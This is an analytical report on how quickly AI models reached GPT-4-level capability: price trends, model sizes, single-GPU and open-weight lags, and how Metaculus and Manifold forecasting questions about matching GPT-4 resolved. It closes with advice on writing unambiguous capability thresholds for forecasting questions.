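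Zhu's result also bears on Lewis's argument that the distances between models on a capability scale are less reliable than their ranking. Six of the benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs of possible contamination. Removing them barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.998), but it cut the main estimate from 0.51 to 0.34 and the estimate that ignores measurement error from 0.89 to 0.38. A hedonic index uses the distances between models, so it can change even if their ranking stays the same.

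For whole tasks, Zhu found no clear decline in price at constant capability, but the evidence is limited. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all the earlier months. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of tasks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu says the new data can't be used to test this because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

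Some price trends don't hold capability constant. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models by market tier and finds that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, equivalent to annual falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. But an economy model in 2026 is far more capable than one in 2023, so these rates don't measure how fast the price of a GPT-4-level model is falling.

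### How large is a GPT-4-level model?

OpenAI keeps GPT-4's size secret. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The last two figures are inferences from speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 a second at $30. Erdil calculated what it would cost to run smaller versions of GPT-4 on a particular chip and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though this could be wrong by a factor of two. The result depends on how much profit OpenAI makes on each token. It also isn't independent evidence that prices fell because models shrank, since Erdil used the lower price to estimate the size.

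Open-weight models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters and scores 127.5 on the ECI, slightly above the March GPT-4. If Erdil's estimate of GPT-4's size is right, Llama 3.3 70B is about one twenty-sixth as large.

A model's "size" can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

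### Models that run on one graphics card

Memory decides whether someone can run a model at home. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits on one consumer graphics card, the kind of chip that people buy for video games:

memory needed = parameters + working memory for the conversation + overhead.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 of those for the conversation and 2 for overhead. If each parameter takes 0.54 bytes after compression, the remaining space holds about 40 billion parameters. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, it would need about 30 of these cards to hold the parameters alone.

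Epoch AI then compared the best models that fit on one card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The average lag depended on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several benchmarks) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena rating | 12.4 months |

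Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than benchmark scores suggest. The Arena figure is consistent with this, because developers can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for voters' prompts.

Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, for example, fits on one GPU and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, against 31% for the June 2023 GPT-4. But its Arena rating was 74 points lower than GPT-4's, which implies that it would win about 40% of votes between the two. The Phi models' lower scores on GSM1k also suggest that Phi 3 Medium was weaker than its GPQA Diamond score implies. In Epoch AI's data, the first model that fits on one GPU to pass the June GPT-4 on Arena was Google's Gemma 2 27B, in June 2024.

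The number of parameters that fit on the card depends on how people use the model, because longer text takes up more memory. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens in an answer. That would take about 15 gibibytes of the card's memory, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Without the limit to one card, the lag is shorter. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI, with a gap of eight points. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

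Both lags depend on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of bootstrap refits, a test that a probably weaker model can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

An average lag is also a poor guide to the lag for any one model. Based on a comparison of estimates, it took 16 months after the release of the March GPT-4 for an open-weight model to surpass it. The true lag may be longer than the averages, partly because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

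### The claims side by side

Some of the figures below only appear to conflict, because they measure different things. The same data from Epoch AI give a 16-fold or a 76-fold yearly fall in price, depending on the yardstick, and a lag of four or six months, depending on the matching rule. Differences between studies are harder to interpret, because the studies also cover different periods and models.

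| Claim | Yardstick or rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained at GPT-4's scale, June 2025 | At least 10²⁵ operations | 33 |
| | An estimate at least as high as GPT-4's | 16, with 8 unknown |
| Yearly fall in the price of a GPT-4-level model | Cheapest model with GPT-4's MMLU score, per token | 16-fold |
| | Cheapest model with GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score, per token | 40-fold |
| | Cheapest model with GPT-4's Arena rating, per token | 76-fold |
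| Yearly fall in price at constant capability | Cost of running models at a given benchmark performance (*The Price of Progress*) | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| | Whole market, per token, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | 1.7-fold |
| | Whole market, per task (Zhu) | No decline established |
| Yearly fall in the price of economy models | Market tier, with no fixed capability (Du) | 1.9-fold |
| Lag of models that fit on one consumer card | Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
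| | Arena rating | 12.4 months |
| Lag of open-weight models in 2026 | Better on the ECI in at least 5% of refits | 4 months |
| | Higher ECI estimate | 6 months |

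## How did forecasting questions about GPT-4-level models resolve?

From 2023 to 2025, many people wrote forecasting questions about when other models would match GPT-4. Most of the questions discussed here were on Metaculus or Manifold. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. The person who writes a Manifold question normally decides how it resolves. Both sites can also cancel a question without an answer, which Metaculus calls annulling and Manifold calls resolving "N/A".

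These questions are a rough natural experiment because their writers wanted to know nearly the same thing about the same few models but chose different measures, matching rules and reference versions of GPT-4.

| Question | Site | Reference version | Yardstick | Matching rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model that anyone can download match "original GPT-4" before 2025? | Metaculus | March 2023 | None in the title | At least as capable | Yes, 23 July 2024 |
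| Will an open-source model have "the capabilities of GPT 4" before 2027? | Metaculus | Unspecified | None in the title | Has GPT-4's capabilities | Yes |
| When will a model replace GPT-4 at the top of the Arena? | Metaculus | Whichever GPT-4 was first | Arena leaderboard | Takes first place | 26 March 2024 |
| When will a Chinese model surpass GPT-4 on MMLU? | Metaculus | Unspecified | Few-shot MMLU | Higher score | Annulled, 7 September 2025 |
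| When will a Chinese laboratory use about 10% of GPT-4's training compute? | Metaculus | Unspecified | Training compute | At least 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations | 28 May 2024 |
| Will there be a "frontier open-source" model on 1 January? | Metaculus | None | None in the title | Counts as "frontier" | No for 2024, yes for 2025, annulled for 2026 |
| Will an open-source model beat GPT-4 in 2024? | Manifold | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | "At least X" benchmarks | Superior performance | N/A, 9 May 2025 or 2026 |
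| Will Meta release an open-source model that outperforms GPT-4 by the end of 2024? | Manifold | GPT-4's launch scores | HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC | Higher average | Yes, 3 January 2025 |

Llama 3.1-405B led to different results in different questions. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) resolved yes as of 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the model. The writer of the Manifold market about Meta also counted it as a success. But the market on whether an open-source model would beat GPT-4 in 2024 ended without an answer. Some traders there argued that Llama could not count, however capable it was, because Meta had not made its codebase public.

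### Which GPT-4?

Some question writers specified a version of GPT-4, such as "original GPT-4" or the November 2023 preview, while others wrote only "GPT-4", leaving traders to ask which version they meant.

Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* required an open-source model to come within a "1% win rate" of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers. One trader wrote "Which GPT-4?" and another asked whether GPT-4o was included. A third thought Nvidia's Nemotron should already settle the question if "GPT-4" meant the original model. AlpacaEval's second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as its reference model, so a trader who looked only at the test could reasonably have assumed a stricter standard than the original GPT-4.

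Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating* used only Arena ratings, excluding MMLU and other tests. A trader again asked which GPT-4 the question meant, and a user who was betting on yes replied, "Any of them". That could mean a model must beat just one version or all of them. In March 2024, a model with the same rating as the June 2023 version would have had an expected win rate of only 37% against the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo.

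The Arena market also had two assessment dates, because its writer planned to compare ratings "as of December 31, 2024" but to use the latest leaderboard update by 20 December. Traders don't seem to have worried much about any of this, since the price was 94% in September 2024.

A question's date can suggest which version of GPT-4 its writer meant. In Manifold's *China will make a LLM approximately as good or better than GPT4* (2023), one trader reported that the Chinese model Qwen-max already scored higher than the March 2023 GPT-4. Another said the same of Yi-Large and urged the writer to resolve the market, since a question from 2023 presumably meant "the old GPT-4". That reading is sensible, but it was the trader's inference, and someone who came to the market in mid-2024 could just as easily have compared Yi-Large with GPT-4o.

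### What happened when GPT-4 lost first place?

NMorrison (2023), in *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top of the chat.lmsys.org*, asked when GPT-4 would lose first place on Chatbot Arena. The question resolved to 26 March 2024, about three weeks before the community's median forecast of 19 April.

Claude 3 Opus took first place, leading by 1253 to 1251 according to TechSpot. A two-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%. In direct comparisons between the two models with no ties, it would take more than 100,000 votes to show that a lead this small was not luck. But NMorrison's question was about the leaderboard, so it had a clear answer even though nobody could be confident that users preferred Claude.

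The rating of 1251 belonged to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus was 68 points above the March 2023 version, which implies it would win about 60% of votes between the two. Willison (2024) commented that GPT-4 was over a year old and that it had taken that year for anyone else to catch up. This is true of the GPT-4 series, but the version that lost first place was less than five months old.

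According to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), OpenAI had regained first place by 8 May with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was rated 1258. The March result is therefore correct for a question about when GPT-4 would first be replaced, but not for one about which company was leading on 8 May.

Traders argued over this distinction in Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, which had a deadline at the end of 2024. One asked whether Claude 3.5 was already good enough. Another expected the question's writer to judge at the end of the year, when Claude would still have to be the best. A third replied that the wording was "before the end", so even a short lead at any time should count. The distinction mattered more because the comparison was with OpenAI's models in general, and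 OpenAI could release a better one before the deadline.

A fixed date avoids this argument. Metaculus' *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5 of the chat.lmsys.org* (2023) was about the leaderboard on 30 September 2023 and resolved no. Forecasters had put the probability at 1%.

### Yardsticks that the writer never finished

The market that resolved N/A, Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, had three criteria. A model had to outperform the November 2023 preview on "at least X standardized major benchmarks", be recognised as superior by a consensus of AI researchers, and be "verifiably open source". The question's writer promised to specify X later but never did, and also never named the benchmarks or said what would count as a consensus.

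Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* required a model to have "matching or better performance" on at least three general-purpose benchmarks that were "reasonably standard at the time". The question's writer explained that the meaning of "better" shifts because people's choice of benchmarks changes. That is a good reason not to fix the list too early, but leaving the list open allows people to choose the benchmarks after seeing the results.

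Suppose a slightly weaker model has a 30% chance of matching GPT-4 on any one benchmark. If the question writer picks three benchmarks in advance, the model has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of matching GPT-4 on all of them. If any three of ten suitable benchmarks will do, the chance rises to 62%. These figures assume that the results are independent, which they usually aren't, so the true difference would be smaller, but a rule of "at least three" is still much easier to satisfy than it sounds.

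The AlpacaEval market had a similar gap. Its writer accepted "any evaluator", so a trader could search for one that favoured the open-source model. It was also unclear whether the allowed 1% shortfall was measured from GPT-4's own leaderboard score or from the 50% that represents a draw with the reference model.

In the market about China, the title first required a model "as good as GPT4", but the writer changed this to "approximately as good or better" after publishing the question. A trader asked whether there were technical benchmarks, and pointed out that the Chinese government and an American user might judge the same model differently. Another trader thought that censorship would make a Chinese model worse. The title didn't specify how to measure capability, so it left open whether a refusal to discuss politics counts against a model.

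Specifying a benchmark did not guarantee that a question would resolve, either. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) specified both MMLU and the type of prompt. The question opened four days after GPT-4's release and drew 64 forecasters. Their median date was 26 May 2025, which had already passed when Metaculus annulled the question on 7 September. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 had both passed the March 2023 GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2024, so the annulment doesn't mean that Chinese models were behind.

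Another question writer avoided testing capability by asking about compute. The threshold in Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) was 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 10% of the estimate for GPT-4. The question resolved as 28 May 2024, about five weeks before the median forecast of its 14 forecasters. Because the title gave the number of operations, a later revision of GPT-4's estimated compute would not have changed the threshold. But the answer is weak evidence of capability, because models trained with similar amounts of compute can have very different capabilities.

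### The missing HellaSwag score

*Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* had the most precise criteria of the Manifold markets. It listed three of GPT-4's launch scores and required a Meta model to achieve a higher average. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, it published scores for only two of the three tests, using different prompts from those used for GPT-4.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1-405B |
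|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.3%, with ten solved examples | Not reported |
| MMLU | 86.4%, with five solved examples | 88.6%, with chain of thought and no solved examples |
| ARC, challenge set | 96.3%, with 25 solved examples | 96.9%, with no solved examples |

The writer looked for a reliable third-party HellaSwag score and found none. They thought Meta had probably left the score out because of contamination, so they dropped the test from the comparison. They then resolved the market as yes, citing the other two scores and Llama's higher Chatbot Arena rating, which was not among the original criteria.

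The missing HellaSwag score could have changed the result. GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0, and Llama's two add up to 185.5, so Llama needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag to have the higher average. It might well have scored that high, but HellaSwag scores depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 scored slightly below 92.5% when Google gave it only one solved example.

The two scores that Meta did report are also weaker evidence than they look. The 0.6-point lead on ARC could easily be luck. The 2.2-point lead on MMLU is too large for that, but the two models took the test under different protocols. Solved examples and chain of thought can both raise scores, so it isn't clear which model the difference favoured.

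Even so, the writer was probably right that Llama outperformed GPT-4. Based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the probability that Llama 3.1-405B was at least as capable as the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is roughly 80%. But the writer's published criteria could not support a yes, and a trader who had bet on no because Meta might not publish all three scores could reasonably have complained.

Contamination caused the opposite problem in the Manifold market on MMLU, where it added a misleading score rather than removing one the question writer needed. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased test questions met the written threshold, but its score didn't show what the writer wanted to know.

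The same kind of gap could affect a market that is still open. Manifold's *Before 2028, will anyone train a GPT-4-level model in a minute?* tests a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a leading laboratory will be able to do this in 2027. The question's writer defines "GPT-4-level" by the academic benchmarks in GPT-4's launch report. A laboratory that trains such a model in 2027 may have no reason to test it on HellaSwag, one of those benchmarks. The writer has said they will use their best judgement if the laboratory reports "mostly the same benchmarks".

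### What counts as open source?

In the market that ended N/A, traders spent more time on this question than on the models' performance. One thought the answer was almost certainly yes if Llama counted as open source. The criteria required a "codebase freely available to the public", and another trader asked what counts as a language model's codebase. Meta had published its training code, and the code for running the model was public. But if the codebase included the training data, the trader argued, no company could qualify, because copyright would prevent it from publishing the data.

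Other traders asked whether releasing only a model's weights would be enough, as when the French company Mistral released models as downloads. One thought it wouldn't be, because nobody can run a model from its weights alone. Another asked whether the writer meant the widely accepted definition of open-source software, which covers licence terms as well as access.

The writers of similar markets gave different answers:

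- In the MMLU market, a model counted if people outside the organisation could get its weights. This included models licensed only for research, and even weights that hackers had stolen and published.
- In the Meta market, the writer acknowledged that people disagreed about Llama and decided to count it.
- In the market with the three-benchmark rule, both the code and the weights had to be openly available, whatever the licence.

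The first answer is far from the usual meaning of "open source", but it suits the writer's interest in malicious use, for which stolen weights matter as much as published ones. After this clarification, another user, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the market was "pretty much equivalent" to his own, on whether a "GPT4 or better model" would be available for download by the end of 2024. The writer agreed. They had settled what access meant, but the writer's market still depended on a single exam, while the title of Kokotajlo's referred to the model as a whole.

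Metaculus' phrase "widely available for download" avoids most of the dispute because anyone can check whether a model meets it, without deciding whether the model's licence or training dataset counts as open.

### When the question writer is absent

Many of these gaps would have mattered less if the writers had answered traders' questions. In the N/A market, a trader asked for a ruling on Llama and got no reply, apparently because the writer was inactive. Traders then had to guess what Manifold's moderators would do. One thought the wording clearly favoured no, but offered to bet on no only at 35%, in case the moderators read it differently.

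Several markets still had a price after their deadlines had passed:

| Market | Deadline | Price | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-source model "as good as GPT4" | June 2024 | 12% | Manifold, May 2025 |
| An open-source model beats GPT-4 (later N/A) | End of 2024 | 76% | Manifold, January 2025 |
| An open-source model matches GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | End of 2024 | 83% | Manifold, May 2025 |
| A Chinese model "approximately as good or better" | End of 2024 | 89% | Manifold, July 2025 |
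| A model as capable as GPT-4 runs on one RTX 4090 graphics card | March 2025 | 35% | Manifold, May 2025 |

The events had already either happened or not, so these prices are not forecasts of technical progress. A price of 83% in May 2025 mostly reflects doubt about how the question would be judged, or the end of trading. Anyone who read it as the chance that an open-source model could match GPT-4 would have underestimated open models.

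An absent writer does not always leave a question without a good answer. Manifold's *Will there be an LLM (as good as GPT-4) that was trained* required a model as good as GPT-4, trained with a tenth of the energy. The writer estimated that GPT-4's training had used 50 to 60 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the threshold was 5 to 6 million. After the writer's account disappeared, a trader on Manifold asked the moderators to resolve the market as yes because of DeepSeek-V3, and set out the calculation:

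1. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a figure that Willison also reported.
2. At a maximum of 0.35 kilowatts per chip, the chips used at most about 0.98 million kWh.
3. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the system gives about 2 million kWh, which is well below the threshold.

The weak point is the power per chip. In a related market on Manifold, another trader used a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a complete server with eight H800 chips, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's training took up to 3.6 million kWh, almost twice the first trader's estimate but still below 5 million. The case for yes fails only if GPT-4's training used less than about 36 million kWh, which can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not published the figure. The other half of the question is much less doubtful, since DeepSeek-V3 was very probably more capable than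 the March 2023 GPT-4.

The related market set its threshold at one hundredth of GPT-4's energy, or 0.5 to 0.6 million kWh, and its creator's account had also disappeared. The trader argued for a yes resolution based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about 0.21 million chip-hours to train. That comes to 0.27 million kWh at the same power per server.

Some of the reasoning in these markets was less careful. An earlier trader bet on yes because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the company's new chips could train GPT-4 with only about 4 megawatts. Megawatts measure the rate of energy use, so his figure could not settle the question without the length of the run. At 4 megawatts, a training run uses 5 million kWh in about 52 days.

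A similar market, *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained*, runs until 2028. Manifold itself manages it, which removes the risk that the question's writer disappears, but the rule for what counts as a match is very loose. The target is about a tenth of GPT-4's training energy, and an estimate will count if it is "roughly within one OOM" (order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) of that. Taken literally, this would allow a model that used as much energy as GPT-4. Manifold also promises in the description to resolve the market "in its spirit", so it would presumably reject such a model, but traders have to trust its judgement.

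### When did vague wording do no harm?

Vague wording often didn't affect how a question resolved if the deadline was late enough. The title of Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* gives a deadline of the end of 2026 but doesn't specify a GPT-4 version or a test. The question resolved yes, with a community forecast of 99%, and any reasonable reading gives the same answer by that deadline.

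On the Epoch Capabilities Index, five matching rules, ranging from overlapping intervals to completely separate ones, give different dates for the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. Whether a question resolves yes therefore depends on both the rule and the deadline. The table shows how many of the five rules give a yes by each of three deadlines that question writers used.

| Deadline | March 2023 GPT-4 | June 2023 GPT-4 |
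|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Before 2025 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Before 2027 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For a June 2024 deadline, the answer depends on the reference version and the matching rule, so traders needed to know both. For a deadline at the end of 2024, the answer is no only if the reference is the March version and the rule requires completely separate intervals. Two years later, the answer is yes even under that rule.

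Traders seem to have applied fairly strict standards to the early deadlines. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists Manifold markets, shows a last price of 2% on Mistral releasing a model comparable to GPT-4 by July 2024. The low price was reasonable, because Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released in April, was probably weaker than the March version of GPT-4.

These cases are not a random sample of forecasting questions, so they can't show how often such questions fail. Disputed markets attract comments and are easier to find than ones that resolved without dispute. Some of the Manifold markets had only a few dozen traders. The outcomes also aren't independent, because Llama 3.1-405B was the obvious candidate in several cases.

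A later deadline helps a question resolve yes only if the threshold stays fixed. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years, but "frontier" normally refers to the best models of the day. The question resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a probability of 15% for 2025, probably the community's forecast, so the yes seems to have surprised people. The release of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December may partly explain the result.

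Forecasters still disagreed about 2026. The community forecast was 64% in October 2025, shortly before Metaculus annulled that part of the question. By then, open-weight models were far ahead of GPT-4 but still a few months behind the best closed models. Whether that counts as being at the frontier depends on the matching rule, so waiting another year would not have made the answer clearer.

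## How can a capability threshold be written so that a forecasting question resolves?

Many of the disputes over GPT-4 questions were about what the words meant, so they would have continued even if the traders had known every model's scores. Decision analysts check for such ambiguity by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read the question writer's mind. A question passes the clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any part of it means. Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls this the clarity test and says it makes sure "we know what we are talking about".

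FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A clairvoyant would know when Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, will announce the move, get a testing permit and carry its first paying passenger. Those dates may be months apart, so the clairvoyant would have to ask which one counts. "Will an open-weight model reach GPT-4 level by the end of 2024?" has the same problem, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which version of GPT-4 is meant, which test to use and how close the model must come.

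A question can pass this test and still never resolve, because the facts that settle it must also be public by the time someone has to resolve it. For example, the clairvoyant would know exactly how much energy OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

### What does vagueness do to a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives the GPT-4 question a 0.3 probability of yes on a strict reading and 0.9 on a loose one. If q is the chance that the person who resolves it will read it loosely, the forecast should be

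P(yes) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

If q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the forecast rises from 0.42 to 0.78, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. A single comment from the question's writer could cause the whole change.

Two forecasters can also give the same probability while holding different beliefs. If q is 0.5, this forecaster says 0.6. A more pessimistic forecaster, who gives 0.2 on the strict reading and 0.7 on the loose one, also says 0.6 if they are 80% sure that the loose reading will apply.

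Vague questions also distort forecasters' track records. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If the question resolves yes, a forecast of 0.42 scores 0.34 and a forecast of 0.78 scores 0.05, so the better score may go to the person who guessed how the judge would interpret the question. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar complaint about vague predictions. "Might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so almost no outcome can prove it wrong. Replacing the phrase with a number helps only if the event is clearly defined.

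### What should the criterion specify?

Good Judgment Open asked which organisation's model would rank first on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2025. The question specified the leaderboard, the column and the time (about 5 p.m. Eastern Time). The higher Arena score would break a tie, followed by the number of votes. The crowd had given Google a 93% chance, and the question resolved as Google. Similarly, Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), about a contest for AI systems, specified which column of the results table to use.

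Even this careful wording had to be clarified when the leaderboard's website changed its layout while the question was open. On 27 May 2025, Good Judgment Open added a note that the "Text Arena" table would count. A fallback rule, such as one specifying which table to use if the site split its leaderboard, could have covered this from the start.

A question about GPT-4's level also needs to specify which version of GPT-4 is the reference. A forecasting sheet written before GPT-4.5 came out used that model's Arena rating relative to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, not a fixed rating. The comparison was to be made six months after GPT-4.5's release. If nobody ran the model on a well-specified benchmark, the question about that benchmark would resolve as ambiguous.

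The sheet's weak point was its reliance on a name. If OpenAI had released the same model under the name "GPT-5", none of the questions would have resolved. The sheet's suggested alternative, forecasting for a fixed date, avoids this problem.

Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* specifies more of the testing protocol. A model matches GPT-3.5 if it scores at least 70% on MMLU, which was GPT-3.5's score at launch, or at least 35% on GPQA Diamond. The market allows chain-of-thought prompting and up to five solved examples on MMLU, but no examples on GPQA. A model counts as open source if people can download the weights and run them, which avoids disputes over whether Llama qualifies.

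The two thresholds are far from equivalent, though. GPT-4 scored only about 33% on GPQA Diamond, so that threshold is above its level. A model needs to pass only one of them, and MMLU will presumably be easier for most small models.

The market's rule on statistical uncertainty is also ambiguous. Its writer will ignore this uncertainty unless the error is extremely large, such as more than 5%. A score of 35% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval that extends 6.6 points on either side, so the exception would apply if "error" means the interval's margin but not if it means the standard error.

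### How close is close enough?

Medical researchers have a standard method, the non-inferiority trial, for showing that a new treatment is about as good as an old one. They choose a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. The new treatment passes if the 95% interval for the difference excludes any shortfall larger than the margin.

On MMLU, with GPT-4 at 86.4% and a margin of two points, sampling error makes the interval extend about 0.8 points on either side of the difference. Four possible scores show how this rule compares with two others:

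| New model's score | At least as high as GPT-4's? | Non-inferior, with a two-point margin? | Significantly higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.9% | No | No | No |
| 85.6% | No | Yes | No |
| 86.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 87.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that scores 85.6% is 0.8 points behind and passes, because the interval extends to a shortfall of about 1.6 points. A model that scores 84.9% fails because its interval extends to a shortfall of about 2.3 points.

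The smaller the test, the wider the margin has to be to be useful. On the much smaller HumanEval, the interval extends about ten points either way, so a model would have to score about eight points higher than GPT-4 to show that it was no more than two points worse. A question writer using HumanEval would have to accept a much wider margin or compare the models problem by problem.

Statistical methods can't determine the margin, which is how far below GPT-4 a model can score and still count as GPT-4-level. One guide from medicine is that a new drug should keep most of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. GPT-3.5, which takes the placebo's place here, scored 16.4 points below GPT-4 on MMLU, so a two-point margin keeps about 88% of GPT-4's advantage. Each model must be compared with GPT-4 itself, because a model two points below GPT-4 could otherwise become the standard for another model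 two points lower still.

### Contamination, missing scores and revisions

Question writers often deal with contamination by banning certain kinds of training. The smallest-model market, for example, excludes models fine-tuned directly on the task. But outsiders can't check whether a model complies if its developer keeps the training data secret. A rule based on scores is easier to apply. It could exclude any model that scores at least five points lower on new questions of the same kind and difficulty than on the original benchmark. GSM1k allowed researchers to make this comparison for school arithmetic. If nobody has written new questions, the original score should stand.

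The criterion should also rank its sources, since a developer and two outside testers may report three different scores. If no score exists, it should specify whether the model fails to qualify or the question is annulled. Either rule is workable, but forecasters need to know which applies because they give different results.

The criterion should name the edition of any index that changes over time, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. With an archived copy, the question can still be resolved as written if the publisher later revises or removes the table.

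### Does precision miss the point?

An exactly defined measure may not be what people want to know about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about short-run indicators resolve quickly and clearly, but people can dispute their importance. The most important questions may take decades to resolve, or may never have an objective answer.

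*Best practices for question writing* describes two ways a forecasting question can miss its purpose. In a spurious resolution, an event meets the question's written terms but not their intent. A question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to be about conflict, could resolve yes because a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. In a trivial pathway, the answer depends on something uninteresting. A question about when a program will play the game Angry Birds at a superhuman level may depend mostly on whether anyone bothers to build one.

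Forecasters may also not read long criteria. A trader in Manifold's market on whether a model would "strongly surpass" ChatGPT complained that people "shouldn't have to read a book" before betting. If forecasters read only the title, precise criteria help the person who resolves the question but don't make the forecasts clearer.

These are good objections to relying on one narrow measure, but they are weaker as a defence of vague wording. A vague question doesn't measure what people care about either, and each forecaster has to guess what the judge cares about. Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions, some easy to resolve and others closer to the real concern. For GPT-4's level, that could mean separate questions about a benchmark, users' votes and an expert panel's opinion. Any differences in how these questions resolve would also be informative.

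### The "weakly general AI" question

The longest-running example of the trade-off is on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would first pass four tests. An earlier title, preserved in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, overstated what the tests could show, and "weakly general" is a fairer description.

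Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the criteria, which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet easily:

| Component | Requirement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Disputed |
| Language | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Probably met |
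| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training condition hard to check |
| Game playing | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration by a single system that also passes the rest |

According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks only the Atari game remains. The article is unreliable on details. It says GPT-3 passed the Winograd test, but OpenAI reported only 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, the version the question gives as an example. Later models have probably passed 90%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, around the 89th percentile.

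The Turing test may not be settled either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest component because it was the only adversarial one. Judges can look for a model's particular weaknesses, whereas exam questions are the same for every test-taker. The word "reliably" also has no numerical threshold.

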